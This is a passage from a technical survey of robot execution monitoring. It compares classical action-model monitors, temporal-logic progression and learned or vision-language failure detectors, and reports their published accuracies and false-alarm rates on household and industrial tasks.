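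Another test of the framework used recordings of a man's morning routine in a real kitchen. The robot predicted where he would go next and how long he would stay there. Normality averaged 0.80 over 14 mornings, compared with 0.51 when nine other people cleaned the same kitchen. The highest cleaning score, 0.71, was close to the lowest morning score, 0.75. Because different people did the cleaning, personal habits may explain some of the gap.

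### Finding where the model is wrong

A robot can also learn from experience that its action model is incomplete. *Plan execution monitoring through detection of unmet expectations about action outcomes* (Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons, 2015) describes a monitor that compares predicted and actual outcomes over many attempts. It looks for kinds of situations in which the difference is statistically significant, and can then suggest a correction to the model for those situations.

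For example, suppose the model predicts that nine grasps in ten will work, and 14 of 100 grasps fail. A correct model would see at least that many failures about 12% of the time, so the total is only weak evidence of an error. But if five of the failures occurred in the only ten attempts with glossy cups, the evidence is stronger, because five or more failures in ten such attempts would have a probability of about 0.16%. The monitor could then lower the predicted success rate for glossy cups and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A monitor that searches many kinds of situation needs a strict threshold, though, because some will look unusual by chance.

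Mendoza and colleagues applied their method to robot soccer, where the monitor tracked how well opponents intercepted passes and looked for situations in which they did unexpectedly well or badly. The method can reveal behaviour that nobody put into the model, but only if it affects an outcome that the monitor measures. A monitor that measured only a robot's success rate at delivering cups would miss the robot breaking glasses, because this would not change that rate. The method also needs repeated evidence, so it can't be relied on to detect the first broken glass.

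### What the question leaves out

*Fail-RAG* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for industrial robots, argues that a vision-language model with a camera can monitor many kinds of operation without task-specific sensors or algorithms. However, the system also retrieves stored information about the robot's processes and gives it to the model as context.

For monitoring, the failures a vision-language model will report in answer to a particular question matter more than the failures it can describe. If the question is "Did the robot put the cup on the table?", "yes" is correct even if the robot broke a glass in the process. A detector that outputs only a word or a probability also cannot report that something else went wrong. It can therefore miss as many side effects as a monitor that checks only the effect "cup is on the table".

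Training a vision-language model on failures doesn't necessarily widen the range of failures it can notice. Pacaud and colleagues write that scarce and narrow failure data severely limit how well these models generalise. They produced a greater variety of failures for Guardian, but these concern the assigned task and not damage to other objects. The seven causes of failure in AHA's training data are also limited to the assigned task.

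The detector of Grislain and colleagues recognised most failures of kinds it had not been trained on, which is some evidence of wider coverage. However, the test contained no successful attempts, and the failures all left the assigned task undone, so the test did not include side effects.

### Successful attempts with undesirable behaviour

Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested side effects directly in *Task Success is not Enough*, using videos they collected of household tasks in which the robot reached the goal but did something undesirable on the way. In one, the gripper moves a spatula to the edge of the table as instructed, but bumps a pot of eggs and pushes it closer to the edge. In others, the robot spills orange juice before pouring the rest into a glass, or stirs food so that a piece of vegetable jumps out of the pan. For safety and convenience, people made most of the recordings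 with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot gripper.

The benchmark has 114 test cases from 51 tasks. Each case includes a video with undesirable behaviour and another in which the task goes well. OpenAI's GPT-4V received the instruction and up to 30 frames from a video. The prompt asked for any "undesirable, potentially harmful, or risky behaviors" and stated that there might be none. It did not ask whether the task had succeeded.

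GPT-4V identified 69% of the undesirable events that people had marked as most important. It did so without being given a list of them, which is evidence that it can notice a wide range of failures. However, the prompt included two examples of undesirable behaviour, one of which was a gripper dragging a pot while reaching for a carrot. This may have made some side effects, such as the bumped pot of eggs, easier to find.

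The false alarms were much worse. GPT-4V also criticised nearly all the good videos, usually for events that had not happened. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision criticised fewer good videos but found only 18% of the marked events. It could process only 16 images at a time, so the comparison isn't equal. These are the shares of videos that each model classified correctly:

| Model | Videos with undesirable behaviour | Good videos | Balanced accuracy |
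|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 93% | 6% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 43% | 72% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4V after people corrected its observations | 78% | 98% | 0.88 |

The balanced accuracies, calculated from the reported rates, show that whether GPT-4V criticised a video was no useful indication of whether anything was wrong. The content of its criticisms was more informative, as 62% of those it made about videos with undesirable behaviour described something that had really gone wrong.

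Guan and colleagues attribute most of the errors to perception. They found 116 grounding errors in 262 criticisms, far more than errors of any other kind. For the last row of the table, people checked whether each event GPT-4V mentioned was in the video, and told the model which ones were not. GPT-4V then usually deleted the criticisms that mentioned those events. The share of valid criticisms rose to 98%, but the share of marked events it found fell to 63%. The corrections could not point out events that GPT-4V had overlooked.

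In another test, GPT-4 received a written account of each video instead of the images, and it found and explained the undesirable behaviour in 110 of the 114 cases. Its general knowledge was therefore enough to identify pushing a pot of eggs towards the edge of a table as bad. But the test was easier than monitoring, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, because the person who wrote "bumps into the pot" had already noticed the important event.

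Given a good and a flawed video of the same task, GPT-4V picked the good one 96% of the time. But given a good video and its mirror image, it rated them equally good in fewer than 4% of cases. It apparently treated every pair as containing a worse video. A monitor usually has only one recording of an attempt, with no indication of whether anything went wrong, so the result for single videos is more relevant.

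Side effects are probably rare in a working robot, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that one successful delivery in a hundred damages something. With the corrected rates from the table, 10,000 deliveries would produce about 78 correct alarms and 174 false ones, compared with about 93 correct and 9,300 false without the corrections.

### Detecting a change before judging it

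A system can reduce the number of false observations by first measuring what has changed and then asking a vision-language model whether the change matters. The first part is anomaly detection, in which a program learns from normal runs and reports departures from them. The system in *Robot Introspection with Bayesian Nonparametric Vector Autoregressive Hidden Markov Models*, for example, calculates how probable the current sensor readings are under a statistical model of the skill. It raises an alarm if the log-probability falls below

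average in normal runs − *k* × standard deviation,

where *k* is a constant that the developers choose.

Anomaly detection doesn't require a list of possible failures, but it still misses some. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) used a detector based on measurements such as force and torque. The detector reliably found misaligned parts and blocked targets in cabling and screwing tasks, but only severe failures in polishing. A camera-based detector in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) missed a collision between the robot's gripper and a door handle.

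An anomaly also need not be a failure. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, added a vision-language model to make this distinction. Their system, FIDeL, learns from at most a few dozen demonstrations of a task and needs no recordings of failures:

1. FIDeL divides the images into small patches and describes each patch with a set of numbers. From half of the demonstrations, it stores the average and spread of these numbers for every moment of the task.
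2. It uses the other half to calculate how much each patch can vary in a normal run.
3. During an attempt, it finds the stored moment that best matches the current image. It reports an anomaly if too many patches differ by more than the allowed amount.
4. The vision-language model Qwen 2.5 then receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration, and a map of the unusual areas. It identifies the change and classifies it as harmless or as a failure.

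If the demonstrations included the standing glass, the map could mark the place where it fell, and Qwen would only have to judge whether the change was harmful. The system directs Qwen to the change even if it is unrelated to the instruction, which a question about whether the task succeeded would not do. In Rolland and colleagues' examples, a person walking past in the background and loose screws on the work surface are harmless, while a spilled cup and a dropped soldering iron are failures.

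Before Qwen's judgement, FIDeL's score for how unusual an image looked ranked an abnormal image above a normal one in 70.5% of random pairs on BotFails, a set of ten household and industrial tasks that people performed by remote control. The next best method reached 65.2%. On a soldering task that a learned policy performed, FIDeL reached 86.7% and the next best method reached 82.6%.

Without the vision-language model, the system often reported harmless changes as failures. In the soldering task, when images with such changes were counted as failure-free, the share of failure-free images that the system classified correctly fell by 23 percentage points. Adding the vision-language model removed only some of these false alarms. The system then recognised 85.8% of the images that showed failures and raised false alarms on 25.2% of the others. The model also dismissed a few real failures as harmless.

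Rolland and colleagues also tested the method from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), part of which checks whether a policy's successive predictions of its own movements agree. On the soldering task, this check ranked abnormal images above normal ones in only 53.6% of pairs, close to chance. A policy that has dropped the soldering iron may still predict consistent movements, so the check can miss a failure that is obvious in the image.

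FIDeL may miss the error when a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, because each image can still resemble some moment of a correct demonstration. A monitor with written preconditions can easily detect this error if its action model requires the first button to be pressed before the second. FIDeL also needs varied demonstrations. In a home where the table looks different every day, a new glass could cause a false alarm. Developers can set FIDeL to ignore unimportant parts of the image, but it will then miss any damage there.

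### Evidence that is still missing

One of the two most relevant experiments asked GPT-4V to look for undesirable behaviour, and the other gave Qwen a map of what had changed. So neither shows that an ordinary success detector, which is asked only whether the task succeeded, would mention a broken glass.

The tests of newer models also didn't measure how often detectors report side effects in attempts that reach the goal. Navasardyan and colleagues asked only about task success, as did Chen. Newer models may well make fewer false observations than GPT-4V did in January 2024, and a falling glass is easier to see than the contact between two parts, on which the detectors in FailBench did poorly. But finding a visible change without being told where to look is harder than recognising it when asked about it.

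Rolland and colleagues collected all the data for *BotFails* (2026) in a laboratory with one kind of robot, so the results may not hold for other robots or in homes. They note that people may not have labelled every anomaly. A detector that correctly reported an unlabelled side effect would lose points, because the side effect would count as normal.

A direct test would need recordings of the same tasks with and without side effects, including attempts that reached the goal and some that failed. Researchers could then give the same images to a model asked whether the task succeeded, a model asked to describe anything undesirable, and a monitor with a few general rules like those of Karg and Kirsch. They would have to count false alarms on the recordings without side effects as well as the side effects found, because GPT-4V criticised 93% of the flawed videos but could not tell them from the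 good ones.

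## Noticing failures in time and judging the remaining plan

How much extra work a failure causes depends partly on when the robot detects it. If a cup slips out of the gripper on the way to the table, a robot that notices immediately can stop next to it, while one that checks only at the table has to go back and search. Either way, the robot also has to work out which of its remaining steps still make sense.

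Suppose the robot opens the cabinet in the first 10 seconds, grasps the cup between 12 and 20 seconds, carries it until 50 seconds, and then puts it down. The table shows when three kinds of check would detect a disturbance, assuming that every answer is correct:

| Event | Success question after each step | Continuous check of "cabinet is open" and "robot holds the cup" | Regression expectations before each step |
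|---|---|---|---|
| Door swings shut at 11 s | 20 s, as a failed grasp | 11 s | 12 s |
| Cup slips at 30 s | 50 s, if the question mentions the cup | 30 s | 50 s |
| Door swings shut at 30 s | No alarm | 30 s, a needless alarm | No alarm |

When the door shuts at 11 seconds, the robot has already received a correct "yes" when asked whether it opened the cabinet. The next verdict, at 20 seconds, is that the grasp failed, and a robot that simply repeats the grasp will reach for a closed door. Regression expectations are the conditions that the remaining steps need, and just before the grasp they include "cabinet is open". The monitor detects that this condition is false, but everything needed to start the plan from the beginning is true, so the robot can reopen the door and continue with the old plan. After the cup slips, the robot needs a new plan, as it did with PLANEX.

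The continuous check is the fastest, but it raises the same alarm at 11 seconds, when the robot still needs the open door, and at 30 seconds, when it doesn't. A monitor can keep that speed and use regression to check only the conditions the remaining plan needs. "Robot holds the cup" is a regression expectation both before and after carrying, and carrying isn't supposed to change it, so it must stay true throughout. The monitor can check it continuously from 20 to 50 seconds and ignore the door once the cup is out.

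### Conditions over time

To do this, a monitor needs a notation for how long each condition has to last. In *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*, Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009) used temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. They designed their system for unmanned helicopters that deliver food and medicine after a disaster. A helicopter picks up a box with an electromagnet, flies for several minutes and sets the box down. If the monitor checked that the box was attached only when the helicopter was about to set it down, it could detect a dropped box minutes late.

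They therefore add a formula to the action of picking up the box. It requires the box to be attached within five seconds and to stay attached until the helicopter starts to set it down. The second requirement has the form "A until B". For the cup, A is "robot holds the cup" and B is "robot is putting the cup down".

After each sensor reading, the monitor replaces the formula with one that states what still has to be true from the next reading on. This is called progression. For "A until B", the rule is

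new formula = B is true now, or (A is true now, and A until B).

| Reading | A | B | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 s | True | False | False or (true and (A until B)) = A until B |
| 30 s, cup has slipped | False | False | False or (false and (A until B)) = false |

The monitor reports a violation at 30 seconds because no later reading could make the formula true. If the cup had stayed in the gripper, B would have become true at 50 seconds, the formula would have become "true", and the monitor could have discarded the formula. The monitor never has to recheck an earlier reading.

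Formulas can also contain deadlines. "Always, within 1,000 milliseconds, A" means that A must never stay false for more than a second. If readings arrive every 100 milliseconds and A is false in one of them, progression adds the requirement that A become true within 900 milliseconds. If the next reading is also false, the limit drops to 800 milliseconds. A true reading removes the extra requirement, and an eleventh false reading in a row makes the whole formula false.

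Such deadlines reduce false alarms. DoReMi queries its vision-language model five times a second, so it would check the cup 150 times while the robot carries it. If the model recognises a held cup 99% of the time and its errors are independent, only 22% of successful runs would pass without a false alarm. Waiting until the answer has been "no" for a second would prevent nearly all of these false alarms, but would delay detection by a second. It would not prevent those caused by a bad camera angle. Doherty and colleagues warn that a persistent false alarm can be worse than a missed minor failure, because it can stop the robot from ever finishing.

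A program can derive the "until" formula from the action descriptions, so programmers don't have to write every formula themselves. The descriptions show that picking up the box attaches it, that setting it down requires it to be attached, and that no step in between detaches it. The formula expresses the same dependency as an entry in a triangle table, and adds that the condition has to last for the whole interval. Designers can choose which conditions to monitor, since some take a lot of resources to sense and some violations are harmless.

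Updating the formulas takes little computation. Even in the worst case, the helicopter's 1.4 GHz computer had time in the 100 milliseconds between readings to update about 2,500 formulas with one-second deadlines, and missions needed a few dozen formulas at most.

When a formula becomes false, the helicopter cancels its plan and hovers. Some formulas have their own recovery procedure. After a failed take-off with a loaded carrier, for example, the procedure can reduce the planner's limit on how many boxes the helicopter can lift. The planner then makes a new plan from the current state. Unlike PLANEX, the system doesn't look for a point at which to resume the old plan, but the violated formula shows which condition was lost and which step needed it.

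Doherty and colleagues tested dropped boxes only in simulation, where the simulator also supplied the location of the fallen box. They tested only formulas about flight on the real helicopter, and the helicopter flew so reliably that there were few failures to detect.

### When an effect should appear

The timing of an effect can also show what kind of failure occurred. Konečný and colleagues, whose robot waiter tests whether its gripper can close completely, specify when each effect should appear relative to its action. "Robot holds the mug" has to become true during the pick-up and still be true when the pick-up ends. If the pick-up takes 8 seconds, the monitor can distinguish two failures:

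| "Robot holds the mug" | What happened | Time of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Never true | The mug slipped away at once and stayed on the counter | 8 s |
| True from 4 to 6 s | The mug slipped after the robot had lifted it | 6 s |

A check at the end of the action would show the effect as false in both cases. The cases differ in when the effect was true, and a record of this also shows the later slip two seconds before the action ends.

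The monitor keeps an earliest and a latest time for each expected change and recalculates these limits as new observations arrive. A change outside its limits counts as a failure. Designers can loosen the limits to allow for delays, but if an effect may appear at any time after the action, the monitor has no clear point at which to report that the action failed.

Konečný and colleagues also found a way to keep more of a plan valid after a surprise. If the plan is to grasp one particular mug and that mug is gone when the robot reaches the counter, the robot has to abandon the plan, even if another mug is there. They therefore had the planner use a placeholder for any mug on the counter, which the robot replaces with a real mug once it has looked. PLANEX's variables served a similar purpose. Konečný and colleagues demonstrated their method in simulation with perfect object recognition, so the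 results don't show how often real sensors would cause errors.

### Monitoring a learned policy

These methods require a plan with named steps, but a robot that runs a learned policy may have only an instruction. Such a policy typically predicts a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the policy predicts again from new images. Agia and colleagues' system, Sentinel, uses these repeated predictions to detect erratic behaviour.

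Each new sequence overlaps in time with the previous one. If the earlier sequence passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the policy may be about to hit it. But a policy can have several good options and choose among them at random, so two single predictions can differ without anything being wrong. Sentinel therefore samples many sequences each time and measures the distance *D* between the two sets. Its score is a running total:

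score = D(1st set, 2nd set) + D(2nd set, 3rd set) + …

A policy can also fail while moving consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. To detect this, Sentinel gives a vision-language model the video so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because a lack of progress is less urgent than erratic movement.

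They tested both parts on simulated robots closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and on a real robot pushing a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs:

| Test | Monitor | Failures recognised | Successes recognised | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Consistency check | 99% | 93% | 14.7 s |
| Box | GPT-4o | 69% | 95% | 21.0 s |
| Box | Both | 100% | 90% | 14.3 s |
| Chair | Consistency check | 80% | 90% | 9.8 s |
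| Chair | GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 12.9 s |
| Chair | Both | 100% | 90% | 9.6 s |

In other simulated tests, the robot moved consistently in most failures but made no progress. The consistency check detected only 44% of the failures in these tests, while the combination detected 93%. GPT-4o needed the video to tell failures from successes. When given a single image of the box task, it classified every run as a failure.

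If the robot lost the cup and kept driving smoothly to the table, the consistency check would probably miss it, so detection would depend on the slower model. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

### Setting a threshold with successful runs

Because failures are hard to collect, developers often set the threshold using successful runs alone, usually with a form of conformal prediction. In the simplest version, they record the highest score in each of several successful runs and choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed. If a new successful run happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the others, which limits the probability of a false alarm.

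The number of runs determines how low this limit can be. A new successful run has a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of scoring higher than all 50 earlier ones. With ten earlier runs, the chance is 1/11, or about 9%. Agia and colleagues had only ten successful runs for calibrating the chair test, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also no longer applies if the robot's surroundings or policy change.

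Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, so a single threshold may be too strict at one moment and too loose at another. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, let the threshold vary:

threshold at time t = average score at t + margin at t.

The average comes from successful runs, and the margin is just wide enough to keep the desired share of those runs below the threshold from start to finish.

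Their system, FAIL-Detect, also learns the score itself from successful runs. In their preferred version, a network learns to turn observations from these runs into random noise with a known distribution. An unfamiliar observation usually lands far from the centre of that distribution, and the squared distance is the score. Nobody has to list the possible failures, such as a square part slipping early, slipping late or ending up tilted when a robot puts it on a peg.

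But as with FIDeL's anomalies, an unfamiliar observation can be harmless. In one test, a robot had to fold a towel that was initially crumpled and had a blue spatula beside it. Neither condition had occurred in training. The robot usually failed, but it could still succeed.

### Earlier alarms and more false alarms

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that tries to distinguish failures from harmless surprises by raising an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed movements are uncertain. FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling several movement sequences and calculating their entropy, which is low if the samples form a few tight groups and high if they are spread out. Two tight groups, such as grasps from above and from the side, therefore don't trigger an alarm.

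The cabinet door might swing shut while the robot is carrying the cup, which never happened in the successful runs. The image would be unfamiliar, but the movements towards the table might be as certain as before, in which case FIPER would raise no alarm. The entropy is a rough test of whether a surprise matters, but only for the next few movements. If the robot later had to put the cup back into the cabinet, the movements might not become uncertain until it reached the closed door. Regression expectations would include the door being open from the moment the robot opened it.

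Römer and colleagues compared several alarm rules on five tasks, three simulated and two real. The last column gives the average alarm time as a share of the longest permitted run.

| Warnings required | Threshold | Failures recognised | Successes recognised | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Set separately for each moment | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both | Varies, calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 84% | 47% |
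| Either | Constant, calibrated on whole runs | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either | Set separately for each moment | 100% | 5% | 2% |

The first two rules have the same balanced accuracy, 0.78, but the first gives earlier warnings and stops 35% of successful runs. The guarantee doesn't cover the first rule's threshold, because limiting false alarms at each moment doesn't limit them over a whole run.

Even the second rule caused false alarms in 16% of successful runs, although Römer and colleagues had calibrated it for rates between 1% and 10%. This is probably because the tests included changed objects and starting positions, so the runs differed from the calibration runs.

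In the same comparison, Sentinel's consistency check without the vision-language model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.68 and raised alarms at 42% of the permitted time. FAIL-Detect's score had a balanced accuracy of 0.69 and raised alarms at 35%. Römer and colleagues found that running totals like Sentinel's detect many failures mainly because failed runs last longer. A time limit on each action, which Doherty and colleagues can derive from the action description, would also detect these failures.

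### Reading the policy's internal values

FIPER and FAIL-Detect learn what is normal for one task at a time. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for vision-language-action models, which are policies that follow instructions for many tasks, including new ones. They found that when such a policy is failing, its internal values tend to move into the same region whatever the task. SAFE, a small network, turns these values into a failure score. They trained it on successes and failures from some tasks and tested it on others.

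On new tasks in four simulated settings, SAFE ranked a failed run above a successful one in 78% of pairs on average, compared with 74% for the best alternative. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each prediction, but it has to be trained on failed runs. For the real robot, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. They set the threshold on familiar tasks, so the guarantee about false alarms doesn't strictly apply to new ones.

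Some of SAFE's alarms are easy to interpret afterwards. In two simulated runs, the policy missed the grasp but went on to the placing movement, and the score then crossed the threshold. On the real robot, SAFE raised an alarm after an object slipped out of the gripper. Checking the effect "robot holds the object" would reveal these failures, though SAFE outputs only a number, which doesn't identify the missing effect.

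Detection times from these papers are hard to compare because Römer and colleagues average over recognised failures only, while Gu and colleagues count a missed failure as detected at the end of the run. Both measure from the start of the run rather than from when something goes wrong, so an alarm 30% of the way through could come long after the problem began or well before it. Gu and colleagues also marked when a person would have judged each failed run to be failing, and concluded that SAFE may sometimes raise the alarm before then.

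### A learned prediction of what follows

Researchers have also tried to learn from data what should follow an action, and Fox, Gough and Long used learned action models to detect execution failures as early as 2007. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, used a world model, a network that learns from video how scenes change. Theirs also takes the robot's next movements as an input:

1. An image encoder turns the last eight frames into lists of numbers.
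2. A predictor combines these with the movements that the policy is about to carry out, and calculates the lists it expects for the coming frames.
3. A second network reads all the predictions so far and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1.
4. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs.

The second network learns from runs labelled only with their final outcome. These are the balanced accuracies on three sets of simulated tasks:

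| Tasks | Average steps in a successful run | Foresight | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The result on LIBERO-Long is less impressive than it looks because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. The policy completed one of the ten tasks in all 50 runs and another in only one run. According to the reported counts, a detector that recognised only the task, and always predicted failure on the four hardest, would score 0.79 without detecting anything that happened during the run. On BEHAVIOR-1K, half of the runs of each task failed, so recognising the task doesn't help, and the 0.78 there is better evidence. But Foresight reached it with a threshold designed to allow false alarms in up to 20% of successful runs.

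Foresight also has trouble recognizing unfamiliar ways of succeeding. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained it on one real-robot policy and tested it on another that could recover from mistakes, its balanced accuracy was 0.52. They suggest it mistook recovery for failure. For example, the second policy might miss a toy lion, pick up a banana instead, and then go back for the lion. In an action model, the goal is for both toys to be in the basket, regardless of order.

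Foresight restores one part of what written effects provided, a prediction that depends on the action. A cup standing on a table is evidence of failure after the robot has tried to lift it, but of success after the robot has put it down. The movements help the system distinguish these situations.

But Foresight passes its predictions directly to the second network, which has learned which series of predictions tend to end in failure. Foresight doesn't compare them with what happens next, as a classical monitor would, so it has no specific mismatch to report. Each predicted frame is a list of 1,408 numbers, and an engineer can't check it for a fact such as "robot holds the cup".

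A program also can't regress these predictions through a plan, because regression needs conditions that the program can remove and insert one at a time. The world model predicts only forwards, from the current images and the next few movements. To predict the result of putting the cup down, it would need movements that the policy hasn't produced yet.

The failure score includes a judgement about the rest of the run, because it estimates whether the whole task will fail. If the cup slips and the score rises to 0.9, the robot has a good reason to stop. But the score could also be 0.9 if the door had swung shut before the grasp, and that failure needs a different response. The robot should then reopen the door and continue, whereas after losing the cup it has to find it first. If the robot also has an action model, it can check the regression expectations as soon as the score raises the alarm,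 instead of waiting for the end of the step.
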